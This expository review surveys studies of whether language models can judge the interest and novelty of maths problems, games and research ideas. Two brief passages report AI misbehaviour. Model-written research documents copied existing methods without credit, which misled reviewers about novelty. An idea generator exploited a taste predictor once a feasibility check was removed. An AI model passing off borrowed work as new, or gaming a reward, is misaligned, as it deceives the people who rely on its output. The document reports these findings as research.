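It may seem odd that a model can beat the ceiling. The reason is that each half supplies only about 15 ratings for most problems, and averages of so few ratings are noisy. The models face the average of the whole group, which is steadier. A standard correction for this, the Spearman-Brown formula, suggests that a perfect predictor would score about 0.92 against the whole group:

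√0.72 ≈ 0.85, and (2 × 0.85) / (1 + 0.85) ≈ 0.92

So even the best model had more room to improve than a comparison of 0.78 with 0.72 suggests.

The problems also made agreement fairly easy. Nearly any judge would find 28 + 13 dull, and one extreme item can substantially raise a correlation across 18 points. The two problems in a pair are often nearly identical, so the set is closer to ten separate problems than 18. The original contest problems are also public, and the models may have read the many online discussions of them.

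### Interest and difficulty

Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, barely distinguished interesting problems from difficult ones. The R² between interest and difficulty ratings was 0.96 for OpenAI's o3 and at least 0.90 for the other three models the researchers labelled as reasoning models. It was slightly lower for GPT-5, at 0.86, and lowest for Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, at 0.41. The average R² for people's ratings was 0.47.

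The comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat. The human figure is an average of individual correlations, each based on one person's noisy, single ratings of only ten problems. The model figures come from averages over 20 answers, which reduces the noise and raises the correlation. A fairer figure for people would compare the group's average interest with its average difficulty. It would probably be higher than 0.47, though it might not reach 0.96. People also varied a lot (the standard deviation across participants was 0.32), so some of them saw little connection between interest and difficulty.

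This weakens the evidence that models agree with people's average ratings. People find harder problems more interesting to some extent, and the set ran from trivial arithmetic to a hard contest problem, so a judge that rated only how hard each problem looked could have agreed with people fairly well. Problems of equal difficulty would be a better test, because difficulty could not then explain the agreement.

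Most of the Mistral models were worse than the other families at matching people's difficulty ratings but best at matching their interest ratings. This is some evidence that the Mistral models' interest ratings reflected something besides difficulty. The DeepSeek and Alibaba Qwen models that reason at length did poorly on both.

On the contest problems, all four reasoning models also tended to reason longer about problems they rated as more interesting. Mishra and colleagues suggest that reasoning length could serve as a proxy for interest. But the models reasoned longer about problems they rated as difficult too, so length may only reflect difficulty. The link to interest disappeared on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, perhaps because even the uninteresting ones take a long time to understand.

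### Disagreement between people

An average rating does not show how much people disagree. If half of a group rates a problem 90 and half rates it 10, its average is 50, the same as a problem that everyone rates 50. A system that keeps only the problems with the highest averages would drop both, even though half the group rated the first one highly.

To compare whole sets of ratings, the researchers used the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one would have to move the ratings in one set, on average, to turn it into the other. For two sets of the same size, each sorted from lowest to highest, the formula is:

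distance = (|a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + … + |aₙ − bₙ|) / n

Suppose three people rate a problem 20, 50 and 80, and a model answers 50 each time. The averages match perfectly, but the distance is (30 + 0 + 30) / 3 = 20 points. Many of the models were about that far from people:

| Judge | Distance from people's ratings of interest | R² between its own interest and difficulty ratings |
|---|---|---|
| People (one half against the other) | 9.5 | 0.47, averaged over individuals |
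| Mistral 7B | 12.4 | 0.41 |
| Mistral 24B | 15.6 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 16.4 | 0.90 |
| GPT-5 | 21.2 | 0.86 |
| o3 | 21.9 | 0.96 |

Mistral 7B came closest to people's ratings, with a distance of 12.4 at a temperature of 1.0, the setting used in the table. Temperature controls how much a model's answers vary. At 0.3, the distance rose to 19.0, so much of the model's resemblance to people came from randomness in its answers. Random variation can produce a similar spread of ratings without representing people's different tastes. The comparison is also mismatched, because 20 answers from one model are more like one person answering 20 times than like 20 people.

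Pooling answers from several models gave a better match to people's answers. The researchers tried every combination of two or more of the 12 models. The best was three Mistral models plus o3, with a distance of 9.07, which is as close to people as the two halves of the human group were to each other. The worst combination was GPT-5 with o3, at 20.6. Adding models beyond the best four tended to make the match worse, which the researchers attribute to similarity between models of the same family.

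With 4,083 possible combinations, the best one was bound to look good on the problems used to choose it. The researchers therefore chose a combination using four-fifths of the problems and tested it on the rest. The distance stayed about the same, at 9.13, although the best combination changed. This supports using several models, but not any particular set of them. It also doesn't show that a pool of models reproduces the variety in human taste, since mixing models with different habits can widen the spread of ratings for reasons unrelated to why people disagree.

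### Why people find a problem interesting

The second group in the study was more expert. One of the researchers attended the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad and surveyed 48 competitors. They rated 11 factors, such as a surprising result, an elegant solution or a connection to other areas of mathematics, by how important each was in making a problem interesting. Each model then answered the same questions 50 times.

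The competitors' answers ranged from "not important" to "very important" on every factor. Most models chose only one or two levels for a given factor across repeated answers. Only Mistral 7B and Mistral 24B came close to the competitors' spread. Mishra and colleagues conclude that people and models generally disagree about why problems are interesting. But this test has the same mismatch as the previous one, since it compares 48 people with repeated answers from one judge. A model could therefore fail it even if it shared the average competitor's reasons.

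Each competitor also rated four past Olympiad problems and ticked reasons for the ratings. The three most common reasons were a simple and elegant problem statement, a solution that needed no sophisticated techniques, and an elegant solution. None of these is difficulty, though a very hard problem can have all three. This makes it more concerning that reasoning models nearly equate interest with difficulty, at least for a system meant to find problems that strong young mathematicians would enjoy.

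Most of the Olympiad problems received only one or two human ratings, too few to compare with the models problem by problem. The study's agreement figures therefore come only from the Prolific group, whose invitation told people to take part only if they found mathematics problems interesting. The researchers note that beginners and professional mathematicians might judge differently.

### Problems written by models

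People wrote all the problems discussed so far. An open-ended system has to judge its own output, and the study's last experiment comes closest to that. The researchers had Mistral 7B, Qwen 235B Thinking and o3 each write 30 "interesting" high-school competition problems. They threw out 12 problems, all by Mistral 7B, because they made no sense or had no correct answer. Thirty new participants, who didn't know that a model had written the problems, then rated 24 of the remaining ones, with 15 people rating each.

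People liked the problems reasonably well, with average ratings of about 59 for Mistral 7B's, 62 for o3's and 63 for Qwen's, and no significant difference between the models. The highest-rated problem, by Qwen, averaged 82.6. It was to find how many four-digit numbers are "balanced", meaning that the digits in odd positions have the same sum as those in even positions. The lowest-rated of the problems the researchers list, also by Qwen, averaged 43.5. Mistral 7B's own ratings had matched people's most closely and o3's least, but people did not rate Mistral 7B's problems higher than o3's.

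The models were much worse at telling which of these problems people would like. The best, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, had a correlation of only 0.336 with people's ratings. This gives an R² of about 0.11, compared with 0.48 to 0.78 on the original set. The correlation was not statistically significant (p = 0.109), and the highest of many weak results is usually inflated by chance.

The models that had done well on human-written problems did not do well on model-written ones either. Across models, the correlation between the two kinds of agreement was −0.45, which was also not significant (p = 0.165). The better judges of human-written problems might be worse judges of model-written ones, but with so few models the negative correlation could easily be chance.

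The researchers suspect that the two kinds of problem are too different. They plotted embeddings of the problems, and the model-written ones mostly formed separate clusters from the human-written ones. A judge trained on contest problems written by people might rely on features that don't mean the same thing in a model's problems. For example, an elaborate setting may be a sign of care when a person writes it, but a model may produce one with no effort.

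But part of the drop may have more ordinary explanations. All 24 problems were attempts at an interesting contest problem, so they probably differed less in interest than a set that ran from 28 + 13 upward, and a narrower range tends to lower the correlation. With 15 raters per problem, the human averages were also noisy. The researchers don't give a ceiling for these problems, so it is hard to know how well another group of people would have done. With only 24 problems, a correlation of 0.336 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.65.

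Even so, the result matters for systems such as OMNI-EPIC, which use a model to judge tasks that a model has written. The usual argument for trusting such a judge is that it agrees well with people on human-made items, but here that agreement didn't carry over to machine-made ones. If this holds outside contest mathematics, the only convincing check would be to have people rate a sample of the system's own output. The result also suggests that, at least for now, it makes sense for models to write many problems and people to choose among them.

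The newest models in the study date from 2025, and later ones may rate problems differently. The study would also be stronger with a larger sample and with problems from research or teaching. A contest problem has a known answer, and a committee has judged it worth setting, so judging one is easier than judging which open question is worth a year of work.

### Games that nobody has played

Poor judgments of model-written problems might come from unfamiliarity. Board games offer a partial check, because new ones are easy to invent. *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games* (Collins, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses 121 two-player games in which players take turns placing pieces on a grid. Most are new variations on noughts and crosses. In one, a player needs four in a row on a 5 × 5 board and only diagonal rows count. In another, a player who makes three in a row loses. The models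 are unlikely to have read about these exact games, though they have certainly read about similar ones.

More than 450 people rated the games before playing them, with about 20 people per game for each question. One question concerned fairness. People estimated how likely a draw was, and how likely the first player was to win if there was no draw. From these, the researchers calculated an expected payoff:

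payoff = P(first player wins) − P(first player loses)

A payoff of 0 means that neither player has an advantage, and 1 means that the first player is certain to win. The other question was how fun the game would be, from 0 to 100, by whatever definition of fun the rater preferred.

Fairness has a correct answer in principle, and the researchers could calculate or closely estimate the payoff under perfect play for 78 of the games. People's fairness judgments matched these payoffs with an R² of 0.62. GPT-4 reached 0.31 when it gave only a number and 0.38 when it wrote out its reasoning first. Among the reasoning models, o1 reached 0.50, o3 0.71 and GPT-5 0.82.

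Agreement with people, by contrast, rose from GPT-4 through o1 to o3, which came close to the human ceiling of 0.82, and then fell with GPT-5. GPT-5's estimates moved towards the results of perfect play, and people don't play perfectly. On a 5 × 5 board with three in a row to win, where the first player could win only on a diagonal, people put the average payoff at 0.12, which is almost fair. GPT-5 put it at −0.63 with little reasoning and at 1.00, a certain win for the first player, with a lot of reasoning.

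The models were first asked to assume that both players play "reasonably". When they were asked to assume that the players play "optimally" instead, o3's answers came about as close to perfect play as GPT-5's, which means that o3 had been allowing for ordinary players' mistakes. GPT-5 seemed less able to account for weaker players. This affects judgments of what people would enjoy, because a game can be exciting to someone who can't see how it will end and dull to someone who can. A more capable model may be a worse guide to human interest unless it can also account for what a person doesn't know.

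### What makes a new game look fun

People agreed less about fun than about fairness, with a ceiling of 0.60 for fun and 0.82 for fairness. Models that answered straight away matched people poorly. Models that reasoned first did better, but more advanced ones were not consistently closer to people. For some games, people's ratings had two peaks, with one group expecting to enjoy the game and another expecting to be bored. Most models missed this split, as they had with mathematics problems.

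Collins and colleagues used o3 to classify the reasoning of the models that make it visible. When rating fun, the models nearly always discussed how challenging a game was and how much strategy it allowed. How often they considered balance varied more, from 48% to 86% of answers depending on the model. The three reasoning models compared the game to a known one, such as Connect 4, in at least 94% of cases, but worked through actual moves in only 11% to 41%.

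So these models mostly judged a new game by its resemblance to familiar ones. This can work, since people do it too, but it helps little with a game unlike any familiar one. A model's visible reasoning may also leave out part of its computation, so the percentages are only a rough guide.

The human ratings come from a larger project on how beginners think. As part of that project, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a much simpler program, described in *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*. It plays each game out about six times and takes the results as its estimate. The simulated players look only one move ahead and are more likely to choose moves that extend their own rows or block the opponent's.

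This program matched people's fairness ratings with an R² of 0.81, almost equal to the ceiling. A version that searched about five moves ahead reached only 0.65, and one that chose moves at random reached 0.47. The pattern resembles the one from o3 to GPT-5 and supports the explanation that stronger play makes a judge's ratings differ more from what beginners expect.

For fun, the researchers took three quantities from the simulated games. Balance measures whether both players have an equal chance and a draw is unlikely, and the reward for thinking measures how far a strategic player does better than a random one. The third is the expected length of the game. They combined them in a formula with weights fitted to people's ratings:

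fun = a + b × balance + c × reward for thinking + d × length + e × length²

The squared term lets the formula prefer games of middling length to very short or very long ones. It reached an R² of 0.57 against the ceiling of 0.60. (A fairer ceiling would be higher, for the same reason as with the mathematics problems.)

That is an impressive result for a hand-written formula, and about as good as could be expected with no knowledge of what people have written about games. Comparing it with the language models would be unfair because they had no human ratings to learn from, so the researchers left the formula out of their comparison. Like earlier hand-written measures of interest, the formula works only in a narrow domain.

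Ratings of fun are also predictions made before anyone has played. Some evidence suggests that they affect behaviour. In a separate experiment, 302 people played 40 of the new games and could offer each other a draw. Players were somewhat more likely to refuse a draw and play on if people had rated the game as fun. This result comes from only 142 offers, and the researchers describe the analysis as exploratory.

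### Evolving a formula for interest

Tsoukalas and colleagues had a language model, rather than a person, write formulas for mathematical interest, and then improved them by trial and error. They built an environment called FERMAT, in which a program starts with a few definitions and makes new ones by applying fixed rules. For example, one rule turns the statement that x times z equals y into the statement that some such z exists, which is the definition of x dividing y. Other rules produce conjectures, and an automatic prover tries to settle them.

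The program chooses which definitions to build on using a short Python function that scores how interesting a concept is, given everything discovered so far. An evolutionary search looks for a good function. A small language model, GPT-4o-mini, reads some of the best functions so far and writes new ones. The program tests each new function in FERMAT and keeps the ones that lead to the most discoveries. In the full method, EvoAbstract, a language model also collects useful pieces of code from the best functions into a library for later functions to use.

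The researchers counted how many items on a prepared list a program rediscovered in 60 seconds. For number theory, the list held 180 concepts, conjectures and theorems from an introductory textbook. For a finite field, a number system with only 27 elements, it held 67. They ran the number theory experiment from two starting points:

| Source of the interest score | From zero, "next number" and equality | From basic arithmetic | Finite field |
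|---|---|---|---|
| None (random choices) | 4.7 | 4.4 | 2.3 |
| GPT-4o, average of 64 functions | 5.3 | 6.5 | 2.4 |
| GPT-4o, best of 64 functions | 8.2 | 9.5 | 3.5 |
| HR's comprehensibility measure | 8.2 | 8.6 | 5.4 |
| Evolution without the library | 10.2 | 22.4 | 11.3 |
| Evolution with the library (EvoAbstract) | 9.6 | 24.0 | 9.8 |

GPT-4o's functions were hardly better than chance on average. They tended to reward concepts with long histories and many connections, which led the program to keep building on early concepts that were not on the list. HR's old measure, which favours concepts that took few steps to make, beat the average GPT-4o function from all three starting points. So a language model that can rate problems roughly as people do can't necessarily write its standards as a formula.

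Evolution did much better than GPT-4o, although it used a smaller model, because it had feedback and kept the functions that worked. The library made little difference, and may have hurt later on by tying the search to familiar pieces of code. Part of the gain over GPT-4o comes from scoring evolution by the best function found in each run, but from two of the three starting points, even the best of GPT-4o's 64 attempts was far behind.

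The evolved functions also had obvious faults. One rated the concept of equality much too highly, which filled the program's theory with redundant and empty statements. The programs found addition, multiplication, divisibility and, from the richer starting point, prime numbers, but few of the listed conjectures. By the time a program discovered primes, it often had so many other concepts that it rarely did anything useful with primes.

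The score is a bigger limitation. It rewards formulas that lead back to the concepts in the textbook, so the taste comes from people. A new concept that mathematicians would find fascinating adds nothing to the score if it isn't among them. The search could also find a formula that leads to divisibility and primes for reasons that have no bearing on what is interesting elsewhere, which would be a case of Goodhart's law. Human ratings of new concepts that the evolved functions rate highly would help to test for this, but the researchers report none.

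An alternative is to learn from what mathematicians choose to use. *What makes a theorem interesting?* (2026) reports that this approach predicts which theorems mathematicians will select, before anyone has used them, about as well as a language-model judge does. The two methods complement each other, so each seems to capture something the other misses. The study also finds that people largely share a sense of which theorems are interesting. Individual authors have their own preferences, but subfields, surprisingly, do not.

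A model's high rating of a well-known theorem may reflect the theorem itself or its fame in the training data. The same doubt applies to the ratings of contest problems. Theorems published after the training data ends would make a better test, because the data could not include mathematicians' reactions to them.

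## SciMuse: research group leaders rate ideas for interest

A research idea mainly has to appeal to the people who might spend years on it, whereas a good contest problem appeals to most people who like mathematics. Gu and Krenn (2024), in *Interesting Scientific Idea Generation using Knowledge Graphs and LLMs*, describe SciMuse, a system that writes project ideas for particular scientists. They asked 110 research group leaders to rate how interesting they found the ideas written for them, then tested how well a language model and a small neural network could predict the ratings.

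### From papers to a proposed project

SciMuse starts from a graph whose points are scientific concepts. Gu and Krenn ran a keyword program on the titles and abstracts of about 2.44 million preprints, which are papers posted online without waiting for a journal. GPT-3.5 and human annotators then removed vague or garbled entries, leaving 123,128 concepts. SciMuse links two concepts if both appear in the title or abstract of the same paper, in a collection of more than 58 million papers, and records how often those papers were cited.

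To find a scientist's interests, the program looks for these concepts in the papers the scientist published in the past two years. GPT-4 removes concepts that reveal little about the person's work. The prompt gives the example of "artificial intelligence", which might be informative for a geologist but not for a machine-learning researcher.

Each idea proposed a joint project for two group leaders, and only one of them rated it. For two-thirds of the ideas, the program picked one concept from each person's list, either at random or by choosing the pair with the most predicted citations. The remaining third used no concepts, as a control.

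GPT-4 then receives up to seven paper titles from each researcher, the two concepts if there are any, and a request for a "creative and surprising" project. The prompt takes it through three rounds. In each round, it lists four settings where the concepts could meet, criticizes each one and sums up. After the third round, it writes a title, an objective and two research questions.

### What the group leaders thought

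Gu and Krenn invited 267 randomly chosen group leaders from the Max Planck Society, a German research organization, and 110 took part. Half of them had published at least 36 papers, and all but six worked at natural science institutes. Each received 48 ideas to rate from 1 ("not interesting") to 5 ("very interesting"), and together they gave 4,451 ratings.

The group leaders gave most of the ideas low ratings. The average was 2.40, and the most common rating was 1, given to 36.7% of the ideas. About a quarter (24.9%) got a 4 or 5, and 8.9% got a 5.

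People's ideas might not have done much better. Gu and Krenn later had seven experienced PhD students write 148 ideas for six of the group leaders, all in physics-related fields, and in February 2026 they had GPT-5.2 write another 160. The group leaders did not know who or what had written each idea. They gave a 4 or 5 to 29% of the students' ideas, 25% of GPT-4's and 33% of GPT-5.2's. These differences could easily be due to chance. But the students had only ten minutes per idea and no internet, so the comparison shows only that the models did about as well as students working under those limits.

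The graph did not make the ideas more interesting either. Group leaders gave a 4 or 5 to 23.3% of the ideas from pairs with high predicted citations, 25.2% of those from random pairs and 26.2% of those written from paper titles alone. The graph does provide measurements for each idea, which Gu and Krenn could compare with the ratings.

### Popular concepts got lower ratings

They made this comparison for the 2,996 ideas that used a concept pair. The table gives rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1 and are 0 when two rankings are unrelated. The first four rows describe the concept that came from the rater's own papers.

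| Property | Correlation with rated interest |
|---|---|
| Number of links to other concepts | −0.166 |
| PageRank (links from well-linked concepts count for more) | −0.176 |
| Citations in the last year | −0.143 |
| Total citations | −0.153 |
| Distance between the two researchers' fields | −0.223 |

Group leaders tended to find ideas less interesting when the concepts were more popular. The effect is weak, but it looks stronger in the paper's plots because Gu and Krenn sorted the ideas into 50 groups and plotted the averages, which hides the variation within each group. The number of links explains 48% of the variation in these averages, but less than 3% of the variation between single ideas, where the correlation is −0.166.

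Predicted citations, by contrast, rose with a concept's links and past citations. A system that chose topics for their expected citations would therefore favour concepts that these scientists found slightly less interesting. Consistent with this, ideas from pairs with high predicted citations had an average rating of 2.35, against 2.45 for random pairs, though the difference fell just short of the usual threshold for significance.

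Popular concepts may have received low ratings for reasons other than experienced scientists disliking fashion. A concept can have many links because it is broad, and a project built on something like "neural network" may be vaguer than one built on a particular imaging technique. Differences between raters could also produce the pattern. If group leaders in some fields work with popular concepts and are also strict raters, those concepts would get low ratings even if no individual preferred obscure ones. Comparing each person's ratings only with their own other ratings would rule out this second explanation.

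Interest ratings correlate most strongly with the distance between the two researchers' fields. Because the rater is one of the two researchers, an idea that pairs them with someone in a more distant field is also further from their own work. Gu and Krenn acknowledge that they can't distinguish a dislike of interdisciplinary projects from a preference for one's own subject.

If it is the latter, scientists also have a familiarity bias, but toward their own specialism. A language model's familiarity comes from what many people write about, so the two biases would often favour different ideas. If a model rated popular concepts highly, its ratings would differ from the group leaders', though only slightly, given how weak the correlations are. Gu and Krenn did not check whether GPT-4o's ranking favoured popular concepts, but someone else could do so with their published evaluation data.

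### Predicting a scientist's rating

Gu and Krenn built two predictors to separate the ideas rated 4 or 5 from the rest. One is a neural network with a single hidden layer of 50 units. Its inputs are 25 measurements from the graph, chosen from 144 candidates, and don't include the text of the idea. They trained it on 75% of the ideas, used 15% to decide when to stop training and tested it on the remaining 10%, repeating this with 100 random splits.

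The other predictor is a language model that is given no ratings. The program shows it two ideas meant for different scientists, along with titles of each scientist's papers, and makes it choose which scientist would be more interested. The program turns the choices into a ranking with the Elo system from chess, in which an idea gains points for winning a comparison, and more points for beating a highly ranked opponent. GPT-4o made about 22,000 comparisons, or roughly 15 per idea.

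Forcing a choice avoids a common problem with model ratings, which is that they cluster in the upper middle of the scale. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) finds this pattern when it compares language models' ratings of research ideas with 25,139 ratings from scientists. A model that rated this way would have underestimated how many of SciMuse's ideas got a 1.

The main measure of accuracy is the area under the ROC curve, or AUC, which has a simple interpretation:

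AUC = probability that a randomly chosen high-interest idea ranks above a randomly chosen other idea

A random ranking scores 50% and a perfect one 100%. Precision is the share of the top-ranked ideas that got a 4 or 5. A random ranking would have a precision of about 24%, because 726 of the 2,996 ideas got a 4 or 5.

| Predictor | AUC | Precision of the top idea | Precision of the top five |
|---|---|---|---|
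| Random ranking | 50% | 24% | 24% |
| GPT-3.5 | 60.4% | 44.1% | 41.0% |
| GPT-4o | 67.4% | 45.6% | 45.8% |
| Neural network | 63.2% | 51.0% | 49.2% |

Both methods roughly double the share of interesting ideas at the top of the list. That would help a scientist who reads a few suggestions a week, but it is less reassuring for a system that picks its own projects, because about half of even the top choices would leave the scientist lukewarm or bored. The network's lead over GPT-4o for the single top idea is 5.4 points, only slightly larger than the uncertainty of 5.0. The lead is clearer for the top five (3.4 points, with an uncertainty of 2.0), though it could still be due to chance.

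The network does nearly as well as GPT-4o without using the text of the ideas, though it was trained on thousands of ratings and GPT-4o was not. This suggests that much of what can be predicted about a scientist's interest depends on the topic and how close it is to their work, and less on what the project proposes. Gu and Krenn ran these rankings in September 2024, and newer models may make better use of the ideas' text.

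The network's results were much better in the original 2024 preprint, with a precision of 70% for the top idea and 60.4% for the top five. In the revised version, Gu and Krenn choose the 25 measurements separately for each split, using only the training ideas. If the earlier version chose them from all the data, the test ideas would have influenced the choice and inflated the result. GPT-4o's AUC hardly changed between the versions.

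Even the revised figures may overstate the network's performance, because the random splits put ideas rated by the same person in both the training and the test data. Some measurements differ from person to person, so the network could have learned which kinds of scientist give generous ratings. GPT-4o had no ratings to learn this from, and its AUC drops when it correctly picks the favourite idea of a scientist who gives low ratings.

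### How much interest differs from person to person

Only one person rated each idea in SciMuse, so we don't know how well another expert could predict the ratings. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether an AUC of 67% is excellent or poor.

*IdeaScientist* (2026) gives an idea of what such a ceiling might be, although for quality and not for interest. Two experts scored the same 50 proposals, all generated by AI systems, and their scores had a correlation of 0.56. The three best model judges had correlations of 0.51 to 0.59 with the experts' average. That looks like human-level agreement, but as with the mathematics problems, the models had the steadier target. If a third expert agreed with each of the first two as well as they agreed with each other, the expected correlation with their average would be higher:

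0.56 / √((1 + 0.56) / 2) ≈ 0.63

So the best models did slightly worse than a third expert probably would have, though 50 proposals are too few to be sure. Agreement did not collapse on these machine-made proposals, though it did on the contest problems that Mishra and colleagues had models write.

Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *TIGER*, measured directly how far one person's taste predicts another's. (This is Shane Gu, whereas Xuemei Gu worked on SciMuse.) Two PhD researchers and three language models each rated the same 2,000 ideas, five for each of 400 research requests. For each of the five raters, they trained a separate model to predict that rater's preferences. They then tested every predictor on pairs of ideas for the same request, where guessing would be right half the time:

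| Predictor trained on the ratings of | Correct on PhD researcher 1's preferences | Correct on PhD researcher 2's preferences |
|---|---|---|
| PhD researcher 1 | 76.6% | 74.6% |
| PhD researcher 2 | 74.7% | 80.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 67.1% | 62.0% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 60.5% | 53.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54.4% | 45.8% |

A predictor trained on one person's ratings worked almost as well for the other person, while predictors trained on language models' scores did much worse. This suggests that the gap between models and people is a bigger problem than the differences between people. But the language models scored qualities such as novelty and feasibility, while the people gave one overall rating. The predictors trained on the models' scores also received a literature review that the others did not.

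The two people may also have agreed more than scientists usually would. They were mostly judging other people's projects, since the requests came from users of an idea-generation service and covered fields from physics to the humanities. In SciMuse, group leaders rated ideas for their own research, where personal interest should matter more.

In Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, the raters did work in the field. Seven researchers in quantum algorithms each compared 15 pairs of proposals, and the system then predicted each researcher's choices on ten more pairs. A prediction counted only if it was correct with the two proposals in either order, and pairs had more weight when the researcher was more confident. A general judge that had learned from a panel of language models, not from these researchers, scored 0.680.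 Adapting it to each researcher raised the score to 0.693, a gain equivalent to about one more correct prediction across the 70 test pairs.

So a general judge achieved most of the performance of a personalized one. However, Fan and colleagues found two researchers who made opposite choices on the same pairs, and a judge that gives everyone the same answer must be wrong about one of them each time. Personal data helped more when the system ran on a smaller language model, raising the score from 0.538 with no comparisons to 0.613 with all 15. Both results are imprecise because there were so few test pairs.

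Some evidence suggests that models do better when given information about the person they are judging for. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, giving a model a persona based on a scientist's own ideas improved its judgments in most settings. Gu and Krenn always gave GPT-4o the scientist's paper titles, so their results don't show how much the titles helped.

A search can still exploit a predictor of one person's taste. Gu and colleagues used their predictors as a reward to train small language models to write ideas. The two PhD researchers preferred ideas from the model trained on their own taste to GPT-4.1's in 36 of 60 comparisons, which could be chance. The reward also included penalties from a separate model that checked qualities such as feasibility and faithfulness to the literature. When Gu and colleagues removed this check from the version trained on GPT-5.6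 Terra's taste, Terra preferred ideas from the version with the check in 69 of 76 comparisons. Without the check, the predictor evidently overestimated by a wide margin how much Terra would like the ideas.

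## Research ideas that look novel: expert ratings before and after the work is done

Nobody carried out the projects that SciMuse proposed, so its ratings show only which proposals appealed to scientists. A system that does its own research spends time and computing power on the ideas it picks, so it needs a judge that can tell whether an idea is new or only sounds new, and whether it would work.

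### A system that scores its own ideas

*The AI Scientist* (2024), by Chris Lu, Cong Lu and colleagues, describes a system that does machine-learning research from idea to written paper. A person supplies a small working program, such as one that trains a simple image generator, and a language model proposes experiments that would change it. The model rates each of its own proposals from 1 to 10 for interestingness, feasibility and novelty.

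In a separate step, the model has up to ten rounds of searching Semantic Scholar, a database of scientific papers, to decide whether the idea is new. The released code carries out every idea that passes this check, whatever ratings the model gave it.

In *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist*, Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) independently tested the system, which was built by the Japanese company Sakana AI. They found that its novelty check let through well-established ideas, including micro-batching for stochastic gradient descent, a standard way of training a model on small portions of data at a time. They blamed the check's use of simple keyword searches. Such searches can easily miss earlier work that uses different words, and language models are good at describing old methods in new words.

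A later version, *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025), no longer needs a starting program, and one of its three submissions to a conference workshop scored high enough for acceptance. But the workshop's reviewers judged finished papers, and people chose which three to submit, so that score is weak evidence that the system picks good ideas.

More careful novelty checks seem to do better. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026), a survey, describes one that ranks earlier papers by how closely their purpose, method, evaluation and application match the idea, then compares the idea with the top ten. Its judgments matched those of experts on 81% of 32 ideas. Another system's novelty scores had a rank correlation of only 0.38 with experts' ratings of 93 ideas, and GPT-5 Mini's scores had the same correlation.

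### Experts compare proposals from a model and from people

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) ran the largest test of whether model ideas seem new to experts, reported in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*. They recruited 104 researchers in natural-language processing, the study of how computers handle human language. Of these, 49 wrote one idea each, 79 reviewed ideas, and 24 did both. Every idea had to propose a new way of prompting language models on one of seven topics, such as mathematics, safety or bias, and be feasible within a few months.

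Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced the competing ideas. For each topic, it read retrieved papers and wrote 4,000 short ideas, of which about 5% remained after the program removed near-duplicates. Claude then ranked these in a five-round tournament that paired ideas with similar numbers of wins. Si and colleagues chose a tournament because language models were poor at predicting review scores directly. When Claude had to choose between an accepted and a rejected conference paper, it was right 71.4% of the time.

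The reviewers rated 49 ideas written by people, the model's 49 top-ranked ideas, and 49 that the first author picked by hand from the model's output. Only 17 of the hand-picked ideas were also among the model's top-ranked ones, so the model and the first author had noticeably different preferences. A language model rewrote every proposal in the same style, and in a small test experts did no better than chance at telling which ones came from a model.

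On a scale of 1 to 10, reviewers gave the model's top-ranked ideas an average of 5.64 for novelty and the researchers' ideas 4.84, a statistically significant difference. The researchers' ideas scored slightly higher for feasibility (6.61 against 6.34), but this could be due to chance. The researchers had ten days and a fee of $300, and they may have kept their best ideas for their own work, so the comparison doesn't show that the model's ideas were more novel than the best they could offer.

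Si and colleagues also tested whether language models could replace the reviewers. They split the expert reviews into two halves, which agreed 56% of the time about which ideas were among the best or worst, compared with 50% for guessing. The best model judge, Claude comparing pairs of ideas, agreed with the experts 53% of the time. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), another survey, correctly states that LLM judges correlate poorly with expert judgment, but the experts barely agreed with each other, so the test leaves little room for a model to do worse than a person.

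The novelty result is more reliable than the rating of any single idea, because averaging about 100 reviews per group removes much of the noise. But averaging does not remove errors that reviewers share, and experts can easily fail to recognize an old idea.

### Copies that reviewers miss

In *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (2025), Gupta and Pruthi gave 13 experts 50 research documents written by language models and asked them to look for existing work that each document resembled. Reviewers, by contrast, usually assume that a proposal is original unless they happen to recognize it. The experts judged that 24% of the documents either paraphrased an existing method step by step or borrowed heavily from one, and the original papers' authors confirmed these cases. None of these documents credited its source, and automatic plagiarism detectors did not reliably catch the copying.

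This is a reason to doubt the novelty scores in Si and colleagues' study. A reviewer's novelty rating depends on which papers the reviewer has read, and a language model has trained on far more papers than anyone could read. It can therefore produce an obscure old idea that seems new to almost every reviewer. If about a quarter of the model's ideas were copies, part of its lead in novelty would come from reviewers not recognizing the sources. But Gupta and Pruthi's 24% comes from a different sample of documents, so it may not apply to the ideas in Si and colleagues' study.

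### What happened when people did the work

*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025; published at the ICLR conference in 2026) is a follow-up study in which researchers carried out ideas from the first study. Participants named the topics they preferred and received a random idea from those topics, without being told whether a person or the model had written it. They could change details such as the dataset but not the method. Of the 66 who started, 43 finished, spending an average of 103 hours on their projects. They wrote up 19 ideas from people and 24 from the model as short papers. Another 58 researchers reviewed the papers and code, with four or five reviewers per project.

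The table compares the average ratings of these 43 ideas before and after the work was done. The last column shows how much more the ratings fell for the model's ideas than for the people's.

| Rating (1 to 10) | People's ideas, before | People's ideas, after | Model's ideas, before | Model's ideas, after | Extra fall for the model's ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 | 1.04 (p = 0.025) |
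| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 | 1.84 (p = 0.001) |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 | 1.83 (p = 0.003) |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 | 1.35 (p = 0.004) |

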